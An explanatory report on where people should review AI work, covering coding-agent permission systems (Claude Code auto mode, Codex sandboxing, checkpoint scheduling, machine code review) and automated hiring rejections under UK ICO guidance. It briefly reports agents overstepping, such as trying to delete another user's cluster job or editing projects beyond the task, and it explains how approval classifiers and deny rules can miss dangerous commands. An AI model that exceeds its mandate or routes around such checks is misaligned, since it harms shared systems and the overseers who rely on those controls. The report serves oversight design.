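*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes rotating people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI. It also proposes matching reviewers' expertise to the work and removing targets that discourage scrutiny. Rotation may reduce habituation, but it can also assign reviewers who don't know the code. For example, a team that rotates its database specialist away from migrations may get a replacement who reviews them carefully but can't tell whether they are safe.

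### Interruptions and ranked lists

Developers and recruiters come to skip reviews in different ways. A coding agent repeatedly interrupts the developer with requests that must be answered before work can continue. A developer who stops reading them still has to click to approve each one or turn the prompts off, so even a careless approval begins with a decision.

A recruiter can stop partway down a ranked list without deciding anything about the applicants below. Habituation doesn't explain this, because the recruiter never sees those applications. Visual search is a closer comparison. According to Caruso and colleagues, a leading theory is that people have a quitting threshold, which is how long they will search before concluding that there is nothing to find. A ranking gives the recruiter a reason to quit early, since the best candidates are supposed to be at the top and there may already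 be enough of them. If the software misreads a strong CV and ranks it 700th, a warning beside the score won't help a recruiter who stops before reaching it.

Developers therefore need fewer requests, so that they can examine the risky ones, while recruiters need to see more of the cases that the software has hidden.

Recruiters also get less feedback than developers. A developer sometimes learns that an approved command was harmful, but a recruiter almost never learns that a rejected applicant would have done well. In some experiments, including one on spotting road hazards, the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people received feedback, so recruiters who open low-scored applications might be less prone to it than developers. But because they would see the score beside the CV, automation bias could still lead them to reject the applicant.

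## Where should a coding agent stop for a person?

A coding agent should stop for a person before it does something that is hard to undo, affects people or systems outside the project, exposes sensitive data, or goes beyond what the developer asked for. It can do most other work alone, preferably in an environment where its mistakes can't do much damage. Unnecessary stops use up the attention developers need for the dangerous requests.

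### Sorting actions by risk

Developers already use these four properties when they decide what to permit. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and then collected 115 survey responses. The percentages below are shares of the 107 respondents who answered questions about permissions.

*Reversibility* is whether the team can return to the earlier state, and how much work that takes. Version control can restore an edited file but not a deleted database column. Of the respondents, 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files than to grant other requests, and 23.4% would never allow it. The type of command isn't enough to judge by, since deleting a table from a disposable copy of a database does no harm.

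*Reach* is how far an action's effects extend beyond the agent's workspace. Most respondents were more willing to grant a request if the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or if the access had clear bounds (81.3%). More than half (56.1%) would never give an agent administrator rights over the machine. Messages to colleagues also reach beyond the workspace. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who configured Claude Code not to approve messages to other people.

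*Sensitivity* concerns the data that the action touches. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more comfortable with read-only requests, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. These preferences conflict when an agent asks to read a file of passwords. Reading the file doesn't change it but could leak the passwords, which nobody can undo, so a request isn't safe just because it is read-only.

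*Fit with the request* is whether the developer asked for this action or only for something related to it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. In the survey, 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that did not match the task. Fit is the hardest property to put into a fixed rule, because the same command can be right for one task and wrong for another. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

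These are self-reports from people the researchers reached through contacts and online communities. They show which distinctions developers find natural, but not which ones prevent the most harm. Designers can still use them to define four ways of handling an agent's actions. The one that takes the least effort is to let the agent act freely in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks it can reach.

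| Class of action | Treatment | Example from the address task |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, inside the workspace, no sensitive data, clearly part of the task | Run freely in a sandbox | Edit code, or test the migration on invented addresses |
| Some effect outside the workspace, or an uncertain fit with the request | Pass an automated check | Download a new software package |
| Hard to undo or likely to affect others, but possibly necessary | Ask a person | Clear a test database that colleagues share |
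| Potentially severe, with no need for the agent to do it itself | Never run | Delete a column from the live table |

An action gets the strictest treatment that any of its properties requires. The "never run" treatment applies only to the agent, so a person or a controlled deployment job can still do the work. Some companies already combine the treatments. According to Vorwerck, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro use auto mode but block recursive deletes, which remove a folder and its contents. An engineer at Gusto switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic published these accounts to promote auto mode, so they are evidence that teams work this way, but not that doing so prevents accidents.

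### How auto mode decides

Auto mode sorts actions in a similar way. Anthropic describes a fixed order in which the first matching step normally decides:

1. Claude Code applies the developer's own rules. A deny rule blocks a matching action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action run. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the later steps.
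2. It approves actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder. Exceptions include files that control the agent's own settings or run automatically when a terminal opens.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier approves, the action runs. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
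5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the developer gets permission prompts again. Approving the prompted action restarts auto mode.

The classifier works in two stages. A quick pass decides only whether to block an action, and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower pass reasons through the same material and clears most of the false alarms. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the slower pass cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases.

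In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the developer had consented. A developer might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The software therefore also has difficulty judging whether an action fits the request, even when it has judged the other properties correctly.

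The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't use explanations to get a command approved, and hostile instructions on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. Alexey Grigorev relied on such an explanation when he let an agent run Terraform's "destroy" command. Auto mode now blocks that command by default, and it also blocks merging a pull request that no person has approved. However, with this limited information, the classifier may be unable to distinguish a resource name the agent found in a reliable record from one it made up.

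The fallback to manual approval starts only after repeated blocks, so it does not catch a single dangerous action that the classifier wrongly approves. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the company's systems. Many of the prompts may therefore concern harmless actions, which could teach developers to approve prompts without checking them. Developers cannot change the thresholds that trigger the fallback. If the agent is running unattended and cannot prompt anyone, the blocked action does not run and the agent continues with other work.

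Auto mode treats some deletions separately, such as a command to delete the user's entire home directory. If the developer doesn't respond in the terminal within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command. This suits a developer who has left the agent running.

A developer can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push". The classifier then blocks matching actions until the developer lifts the limit. But it finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, so the limit can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when a developer needs a guarantee. Jason Lemkin's "code and action freeze" on Replit was also an instruction given in conversation.

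### Codex and limits on location

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also combines several controls, which Yan lists as approval modes, fixed policies and a sandbox that the operating system enforces. According to Salerno and colleagues, organisations can manage the sandbox's limits centrally, and developers can approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer.

A sandbox restricts where an agent can act, whereas auto mode's classifier also tries to assess what an action means. If the sandbox has no route to the live database, the agent can't delete anything there, even if it misunderstands an ambiguous instruction. But if there is a route, the sandbox can't distinguish a necessary change from a disastrous one. Claude Code offers both a sandbox and auto mode, and developers can use them together. GitHub similarly limits where its coding agent can put code, letting it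 push to a dedicated branch but not directly to the project's main one.

Granting permission for a whole session reduces prompts, but one hurried click can then approve later actions too. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline rather than a preference. They advise that tools should not treat it as evidence that the user wants the same answer in future.

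### Rules written in advance

If people decide carelessly when prompts interrupt them, deciding beforehand might help. Yan tested this with the 113 non-developers who supervised an assistant through a simulated day. One group received a prompt for every action, and another only for actions that an AI model had flagged. Before the day began, the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

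| Group | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Model chose what to ask about | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than approving each action. The adjusted gap with the model-review group was 14.5 points, but it was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

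Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Most of the overreaching actions therefore triggered prompts, and participants approved 133 of 199. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, while "never" rules blocked 31 without a prompt.

People in the rules group approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of this gap may be because the strictest people had already chosen "never" and so saw fewer prompts. But that can't explain why the rules group stopped fewer overreaching actions in total, because that total includes the actions their rules blocked. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, but Yan did not test this. The groups were also not fully comparable, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone.

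In the model-review group, the AI model flagged all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved 46% of them. Asking at the right moments did not make people's answers reliable, though it cut the number of prompts by almost half and blocked about the same share of overreach as in the group that had to review every action.

For a coding team, an "ask" rule is useful when the answer depends on the situation. If the answer should always be no, a "deny" rule means the developer doesn't have to be careful every time. The rule also has to match the actions it is meant to cover. Yan built software that sorted an agent's tools into plain-language categories, and in a simulation its "never" rules failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have blocked.

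### When to check a task with many steps

Sorting actions identifies the dangerous steps, but an agent can also waste an hour on harmless steps that follow from an early mistake. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats deciding when to check as a scheduling problem. Checking after every step takes too long, but if users check only at the end, one early error can spoil all the later work.

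In an initial observation, eight people used three commercial agents. They usually checked whether the result looked right and, if it didn't, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then corrected the first wrong step, and the agent redid the work from there.

The model puts a time on each part of this pattern. Suppose the person has verified the first *i* steps, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

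T[i, j] = C + P × V[j] + Σ F(m) × (D + K + R + V[m − 1])

where the sum covers every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, and

- C is the time the person needs to confirm the result after step *j*;
- P is the probability that all the steps since the last check are correct, found by multiplying their success probabilities;
- V[j] is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, using the best choice of later checks;
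- F(m) is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one;
- D is the time to inspect the steps up to *m*, K the time to explain the correction, and R the time for the agent to redo steps *m* to *j*.

Every check takes effort from the person. If everything is right, only the rest of the task remains. If something is wrong, they also have to find and correct the mistake, redo the affected work, and continue from the last step known to be good. The algorithm starts from the compulsory check at the end of the task and works backwards, finding the best next check from each point.

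Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with five steps whose success probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. Correction time doesn't affect which schedule is best, because every error needs correcting wherever the checks are. The best schedule is to check after steps 2 and 5. The first two steps are both correct only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7), compared with 65% for all of the last three, so it is worth checking the first two before building on them. If the first check shows that step 2 was wrong, the agent corrects it and the next check comes after step 3.

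Solving the equation for each possible first check shows how much the choice of that check matters. The times don't include corrections or the agent's first attempt at each step.

| First check after | Expected time |
|---|---:|
| Step 1 | 7.7 |
| Step 2 | 7.5 |
| Step 3 | 7.9 |
| Step 4 | 8.4 |
| Step 5 | 8.9 |

Waiting until the end to check takes about 18% longer than checking at the best point, but checking one step away from that point adds little time. A team therefore doesn't need precise success probabilities to benefit. The researchers' simulations support this, since schedules that placed about the right number of checks at random did only slightly worse than the model's schedules.

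The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They did each kind of task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds (13.54%), and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which took about 29% less time. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and tasks with late errors took 4.5% longer.

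The model minimises time rather than harm, so it treats deleting a customer table as just a step the agent may have to redo. In a simulated 16-step task with 99% reliable steps, it placed only one check, at the end. All of its checks come after the steps they cover, which is too late if a step can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

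The model also assumes that a check finds the error. In the first study, participants missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials, and programmers missed far more of the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Once a person wrongly confirms a step, that step and everything before it count as correct in the model, so later diagnosis won't go back that far. Participants in the main experiment also had unusually good reason to expect errors, because six of each person's seven trials contained one. The schedule is best used to decide when to review reversible work, with separate checkpoints before anything irreversible.

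### Dividing code review between people and machines

A team can usually revert a merge, so it has less reason to require a person's approval before a merge than before a destructive command. The Claude Code team has acted on this. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Claude writes about 90% of the tool's code and that machines now do most of the reading.

Before the agent opens a pull request, it runs the tests, and a second agent that hasn't seen the earlier work reviews the change. Once the pull request is open, a group of agents looks for bugs, and others vote on whether each finding is real. A separate review covers security. A failed test or an unresolved finding blocks the merge.

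A classifier then estimates the risk of the change and decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Some parts of the code always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that control automated tests, and notes that an agent's approval never counts as a person's. After the merge, Anthropic's employees use the new version before customers get it, and the team can quickly switch off or reverse a faulty change.

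The team aims for most changes to involve at most one person, who can be the author, so a change can meet the goal without independent human review. GitHub, by contrast, does not let developers approve work they asked Copilot to do.

Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. The lower revert rate is encouraging, but the number of faulty changes may not have fallen. If merges exactly doubled and the revert rate fell by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would rise by 20%. Reverts also include only problems that somebody noticed, and no comparison group kept using the old process.

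Machine review can also waste effort. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. According to paddo, the reviewing agent now stops after three rounds and prompts the author to rethink the change.

Paddo mainly objects that every automated reviewer is Claude, so the reviewers may share blind spots. In paddo's own projects, a model from another company reviewed changes 51 times after Claude had reviewed them, and 29 of these reviews found a serious bug. These figures are rough because twelve of the 29 came from one large pull request, some of the bugs may have appeared after Claude's review, and Claude judged which findings were genuine. They are still a reason not to count several votes from one model as independent opinions.

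Anthropic's products, like its own team, have moved toward letting Claude approve some changes. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* said that the review product would not approve pull requests because "that's still a human call". *Claude Approvals* describes a policy file in which a team sets how many people must approve changes to each part of its code, and where Claude may approve. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. A team can therefore require human approval for database migrations and let Claude approve routine changes.

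### Four checkpoints for the address migration

The online shop's agent might take a hundred or more actions to complete the address migration, but only a few need a person.

| Checkpoint | What triggers it | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Any task that changes the structure of the database | Whether the order of steps keeps the old addresses safe |
| Destructive command | Deleting data outside the agent's disposable copy | Whether to delete this particular data |
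| Merge | A change to the migration files | Whether the script does what the plan described |
| Deployment | The job is about to change the live table | Whether to run this version now |

At the plan checkpoint, the developer should insist on two separate migrations. One adds the new columns and copies the addresses into them. The other deletes the old column, and runs only after the shop has used the new columns for a while. Splitting the work this way makes most of it reversible before the agent has written any code. Intermediate checks also saved the most time on early errors in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, and Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual actions.

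After approval, the agent can edit the code and test both migrations on a copy of the table filled with invented addresses. It doesn't need to ask a person for permission during this work, because the copy contains no real customer data and the team can recreate it. If the agent has to download a new package, an automated check can handle the request.

The destructive-command checkpoint should rarely appear. The agent shouldn't have a password for the live database, so that it cannot delete data there and no prompt is needed. A deny rule adds some protection, but Claude Code's rules match a command as written, so a different command with the same effect might get through. A prompt makes sense if, for example, the agent is about to clear a test database that other developers also use. The developer can find out whether anyone needs the data, but the agent or a classifier may not have that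 information.

At the merge, automated tests and reviews can cover the ordinary code that displays addresses. The migration scripts need human review even if the classifier rates their risk as low, because running a faulty script can destroy data. The reviewer can compare the scripts with the approved plan and check that the first one doesn't change the old column.

Deployment needs its own approval because the live table may have changed since the merge and somebody has to confirm that a recent backup exists. The deployment job should run exactly the script that the reviewer approved, with no further changes by the agent. Deleting the old column requires another deployment approval, perhaps weeks later. Until the column is deleted, the shop still has the original address if the script has put a customer's city in the postcode column.

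## Where should people enter a hiring process?

A person should decide on each rejection before it takes effect, or the employer should treat the rejection as automated and give the candidate the rights that apply to automated decisions. Many employers instead have people focus on the candidates who scored well. A coding team can pick out a few dangerous commands among hundreds of harmless ones, but an employer with 1,000 applicants for one job has to reject nearly all of them, and each rejection matters to the person who receives it.

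### What the UK regulator found

The ICO contacted 37 employers during 2025 for a report it published in March 2026. According to the report's *Introduction*, most of them thought the rules on automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them. The ICO concluded that 16 were probably making solely automated decisions about candidates, and all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

These numbers don't show how common the problem is, because the ICO looked for employers likely to use such tools, partly by reading customer case studies on vendors' websites. It studied the employers' processes, not what happened to applicants. It also cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of respondents reported automating rejections entirely.

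Employers generally argued that their managers had to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and select candidates for the next stage by hand. But when the ICO examined this, employers could not consistently show that they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. The scores therefore determined which candidates got a manager's attention before the manager had judged anyone.

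This can put candidates for the same job in different legal positions. In the ICO's red, amber and green example, a person decides about the green candidates and the software decides about the red ones. Either could decide about an amber candidate, depending on whether the manager got to them, and the candidate would have no way of knowing which.

The manager's training already covered reviewing all the scores, so a reminder probably won't help. The employer could give the manager fewer applications so that they can read every profile, as the recruiter does in the ICO's contrasting example. Otherwise, it should accept that the red rejections are automated.

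### Interviews come too late and settings too early

Many employers would say that nobody gets hired without meeting a person. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* describes such a process. Candidates take a test or answer a chatbot's questions, and software scores each one for fit, rejects everyone below a pass mark and ranks the rest. Managers interview the top candidates and reject the others manually, without considering every application.

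The ICO counts two solely automated decisions here, one at the pass mark and one at the ranking. Only the choice after the face-to-face interview is a human decision. It cannot make up for the earlier ones because the interviewer meets only people the software ranked highly. The interviewer can turn down someone the software overrated, but never meets the people it wrongly rejected. Good interviews may therefore produce good hires without correcting any of the wrong rejections.

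In the ICO's view, setting the weights beforehand comes too early to count as human involvement in each decision. The weights may not fully determine the scores either. For *Humanless Resources*, the campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms in early 2026. On one of them, Talenteria, it created ten identical listings for a legal job and applied to each with the same CV. The scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The job criteria were the same each time, so the recruiter's choices could not explain the difference.

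On the other platform, Manatal, the group added a requirement for one of six languages, including English. A candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. The software may have inferred knowledge of English from the CV itself, but it did not explain the increase.

The ICO's exception for yes-or-no knock-out questions is harder to apply when software has to interpret the answer. Talenteria's knock-out feature accepted short written answers, and Privacy International used it to ask which programming languages an applicant knew. An answer that included Rust, C++ and Python got one star out of four and the label "No match", partly because it left out Java and C#. The software had evaluated the answer, so the ICO's exception would probably not cover an automatic rejection based on it. Talenteria told Privacy International that employers should generally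 use these questions for strict requirements, such as a licence or permission to work.

### Five places to put a reviewer

Suppose software recommends 60 of the 1,000 applicants for the customer service job and marks the other 940 for rejection. Suppose also that 47 of the 940, or 5%, deserved to go forward, and that a recruiter who reads an application always recognises such a mistake. The 5% error rate and the recruiter's perfect accuracy are both assumptions for illustration, and the second is generous.

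| Who gets a human review | Who is protected | Wrong rejections that remain | Can it meet the six conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | All 1,000 applicants | None | Yes |
| All proposed rejections | The 940 | None, though some people may go forward wrongly | Yes, for rejections |
| The 100 just below the cut-off | Those 100 | Any further down the ranking | Only for those 100 |
| A random 100 of the rejections | Those 100 | About 42 of 47 | Only for those 100 |
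| Anyone who appeals | Those who ask | Probably most of the 47 | No, because the review follows the decision |

Where a review sits in the hiring process determines whether it happens early enough to affect the decision and which applicants it covers. Reviewers also need evidence beyond the score, the knowledge to judge it, enough time, and freedom to disagree. These conditions depend on how the employer runs the review.

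*Reviewing everyone* lets the recruiter compare candidates on both sides of the cut-off. This matters when there are only 30 interviews, because each reinstated applicant may take someone else's place. The ICO says a person should choose between similarly qualified candidates, but may consider the software's recommendation. Recruiters will still make some mistakes, since they can misjudge a CV or follow a bad score. The main drawback is the time it takes, about 50 hours here.

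*Reviewing all proposed rejections* saves very little work here, because the recruiter still reads 940 applications. It also misses applicants the software overrated, who stay in the process at least until the interview. It makes more sense when the software rejects only a small share of applicants.

*Reviewing candidates near the cut-off* works best when errors are small. Privacy International later set a cut-off of 6 on Talenteria. Two of its identical legal applicants scored below 6, while the others passed. A person reviewing applicants on both sides of the cut-off would have seen the same CV.

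However, the band has to be at least as wide as the variation in scores. The gap between the highest and lowest scores for the legal CV was 1.73 points, so a recruiter might have to read every application that scored between about 4.3 and 6, which could be hundreds. An employer could instead score each CV several times and have a person review any CV whose scores fall on both sides of the cut-off. This would miss a CV with an unusual layout that the software misreads the same way every time and always ranks around 700th.

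An employer also needs to check that the platform applies the cut-off as set. All of Privacy International's applicants for a technologist job scored below 6, but the platform moved only two of them to the "Reject" folder. It did not move others with the same score as those two.

*Reviewing a random sample* can reveal mistakes anywhere in the ranking. A sample of 100 would contain about five of the 47 wrong rejections. Finding five would suggest an error rate of 5%, but because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%, or roughly 15 to 105 of the 940 rejections. This estimate is precise enough to show that the tool needs attention.

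Sampling does much less for the applicants. The recruiter can reinstate the five, but the other 42 stay rejected because nobody has read their applications. An applicant ranked 700th has about a one-in-nine chance of being in the sample. A sample therefore measures how well the tool works, but it doesn't give the remaining 840 rejections a human review.

A sample can protect other applicants if the employer draws it before sending any rejections and has decided what to do with the result. For example, the employer might read all the remaining applications if more than three decisions in a sample of 100 were wrong.

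*Reviewing only on appeal* relies on candidates to find the mistakes. If 2% of the 940 appeal, and wrongly rejected candidates are no more likely to appeal than the rest, the recruiter reads 19 applications and corrects about one of the 47 mistakes. If wrongly rejected candidates are five times as likely to appeal, the recruiter corrects about five. Employers almost always told the ICO that rejected candidates rarely query or contest a decision. The regulator could not tell why. Some candidates may accept the result, and others may not know that software made the decision or that they can challenge it.

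### Accepting that the decision is automated

The ICO says UK employers can either arrange meaningful human involvement for every candidate or let the software decide and apply the legal safeguards. The law firm DLA Piper expects many employers with large numbers of applications to let the software decide, because involving a person in each decision is difficult. In one ICO example, a company receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles.

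Under those safeguards, candidates can contest a decision and obtain a human review. They can also ask how the employer reached the decision, according to the ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* says employers should explain how they use the tool to make decisions, how accurate it is and what safeguards exist. Employers don't have to reveal enough for candidates to game the system.

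Candidates need information about the particular decision as well as a general privacy notice, though many employers thought the notice was enough. For the customer service job, the employer could explain in the rejection email that software scored the application and no person read it. The email could also give the main reasons for the low score and link to a form where the applicant can correct a mistake, add information and request a human review.

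The form only helps if candidates know about it and someone handles their requests. In one ICO case study, an employer used an AI chatbot to conduct and score first interviews. It told candidates by email about their right to human intervention but had no procedure for providing it. Another employer had an online form but mentioned it only in a privacy notice that it never pointed candidates to during recruitment.

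Handling requests may also become harder. DLA Piper notes that people are increasingly willing to use their data rights, often with AI-generated requests, and that the ICO's guidance has little practical detail on managing these requests. If a third of the 940 rejected applicants asked for a review, a recruiter would have more than 300 applications to read. The employer also needs to keep some interview places open for applicants whose appeals succeed.

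This route is narrower in the EU, where the GDPR's prohibition still applies. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, says the coordinated enforcement planned for 2027 will cover both that prohibition and candidates' right of access to information about automated screening.

The best argument for open automation is that it gives candidates more than a nominal human review does. When a manager rejects a CV at a glance, the candidate gets neither a real human decision nor the rights that come with an automated one. Human review may also add little accuracy. In the JRC experiment, professionals who were free to overrule an AI chose worse candidates than the AI would have.

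However, the safeguards leave it to rejected applicants to start a review, and applicants have much less information than the employer. In research for the ICO, people were generally comfortable with automated CV filtering but warier of online behavioural assessments. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) also cites a government survey in which 91% of UK adults had concerns about computers increasingly making important decisions about them without human involvement.

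Candidates are better protected if the employer reads every application properly. When an employer can't do this, openly automated rejections with a working review process are better than having staff click through hundreds of applications without really deciding on them.

### How consistent is automated treatment?

The ICO lists consistency as one benefit of automation. A manager may read some applications and skim others, while software puts every application through the same process.

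The same process can give different results, as the varying scores for one legal CV showed. Privacy International also gave identical scripted answers in repeated AI video interviews for that job, and the scores ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. Talenteria has since updated its AI models and scoring. In its reply, Talenteria (2026) acknowledged some variability but pointed out that qualified people may also weigh a CV differently. Privacy International did not ask recruiters to score the CVs, so its test cannot show whether people would have been more consistent.

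Software can also make the same mistake consistently. Both platforms scored the CVs that the group generated with ChatGPT higher than its human-written ones, even though the ChatGPT CVs had placeholder text where the degree subject should have been.

When several employers use the same software, the same mistake can count against an applicant at each of them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) analysed hiring assessments by the company pymetrics and found 42 models that screened applicants for more than one employer. Rejection by one of these models at one company meant rejection at any other company using it. In an earlier study of 83,000 applications to 108 large US firms, rejections followed the pattern expected if each firm had decided independently. Disagreement between recruiters is unfair in one sense, but it gives a rejected applicant a chance elsewhere.

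*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared hiring algorithm doesn't necessarily leave more people without jobs. If firms hire from the same ranking, the top candidates take the first jobs and the remaining firms hire the people ranked next. The same number of people may end up without a job as if each firm used its own algorithm, though they would probably be different people. That would be especially worrying if they disproportionately belonged to one race or gender. The argument depends on firms choosing from whoever is still available. If every firm applies the same fixed pass mark, an applicant who falls below it stays rejected even after others find jobs.

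### AI interviews that inform a human choice

Software can collect new evidence for a recruiter as well as score the application. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two field experiments on the recruitment platform micro1. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1.

The AI interview took 30 to 40 minutes and included follow-up questions and, for technical jobs, a short coding task. Recruiters received a report on each candidate that rated each skill from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", then chose who would meet a hiring manager. The managers did not see the reports or know which candidates recruiters had chosen using them.

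In the first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four kinds of technical job completed the interview. The researchers randomly assigned them either to recruiters who saw only the résumé and an automated résumé score or to recruiters who also saw the AI report. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without it. The difference was 17.5 percentage points, counting no-shows as failures.

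The second experiment tested the whole process on 34,493 applicants for a junior software job. The researchers randomly assigned 25,536 of them to a process that began with an AI interview, and the rest to ordinary résumé screening. Recruiters shortlisted 35 people from each group. In the AI-interview group, 19 of the 35 (54%) passed the final interview, compared with 12 (34%) in the résumé-screening group, a difference of 20 percentage points.

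Both estimates are uncertain because few people reached the final interview. The confidence interval runs from about 1 to 34 points in the first experiment and from slightly below zero to 43 points in the second. After adjusting for candidates' characteristics, the differences were larger, at 29 and 26 points, and less likely to be due to chance.

The AI interview seems to have helped by testing the skills that candidates claimed on their résumés. About 21% of candidates who completed the interview in the second experiment had listed at least one required skill that the AI rated "Not Familiar". An independent developer reviewed 60 transcripts and agreed with 96.1% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown a skill. In the first experiment, recruiters with the report chose candidates with lower résumé scores but stronger demonstrated skills.

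Recruiters chose better finalists, but the results don't show whether the process rejected the right people. In the second experiment, about 6,400 of those invited completed the AI interview, and only 287 of them met the platform's pass threshold. Recruiters could shortlist anyone, but in practice they focused on those who had passed, so they chose 35 people from a group that software had already narrowed to a few hundred. The ICO would probably find the same problem here as with unread red candidates, at least for the roughly 6,100 who completed the interview but did not pass.

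Applicants also did most of the extra work. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 4,170 hours on interviews, while recruiters saved about 78. After accounting for résumé scores and other characteristics, the researchers found little relationship between whether applicants dropped out and their predicted chance of passing. But Aka and colleagues cite another experiment, by Avery and colleagues, in which an AI-evaluated interview particularly deterred women and the most qualified applicants.

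The experiments covered junior technical jobs, where résumés contain little reliable information, and Aka and colleagues regard the gains as the upper end of what AI interviews can deliver. They did not measure how people performed once hired. A company hiring for customer service can't assume it would see the same improvement.

### A process for the customer service job

The company can start with yes-or-no questions about strict requirements, such as the right to work. If it has enough recruiters to read the remaining applications, they should do so before anyone receives a rejection. They can still use the fit score to organise the work, as long as they read the low-scoring applications too.

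If the company can't manage that, it should describe the low-score rejections as automated. Before sending them, a recruiter could read the applications near the cut-off, so that a person decides the borderline cases. The recruiter could also read a random sample of the rest, which can reveal a fault that affects candidates with much lower scores.

The company could then include reasons and a review form with each rejection, and keep a few of the 30 interview slots open for a week. If an applicant ranked 700th points out that the software missed five years of call-centre work, the recruiter can check the CV and still offer an interview.

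## What should the reviewer be shown?

Reviewers need to see the evidence that could reveal a mistake and be able to distinguish it from the software's account of its own work. Approval screens often show that account first, such as a coding agent's summary or a candidate's fit score with a few highlighted phrases. Better layouts can save reviewers time, but in experiments they have been much less successful at making reviewers' judgements more accurate.

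### Long traces and short checklists

A trace is the record of an agent's steps, reasoning text and results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues at Microsoft ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, to test how well people can check the trace of the team's web-browsing agent.

In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace, which lists every action and adds a summary for each group of actions. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them worked out the correct answer.

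The second study tested three shorter displays on finished tasks: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to screenshots, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true of a correct answer, for example that a search for train tickets covers the right day. An assumption is something the agent decided because the user hadn't specified it, such as whether the family lives in the state and qualifies for a discount.

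| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flowchart | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

The tasks differed between displays, so these figures are only roughly comparable. But the flowchart's poor result fits participants' tendency to accept wrong answers when the process looked reasonable.

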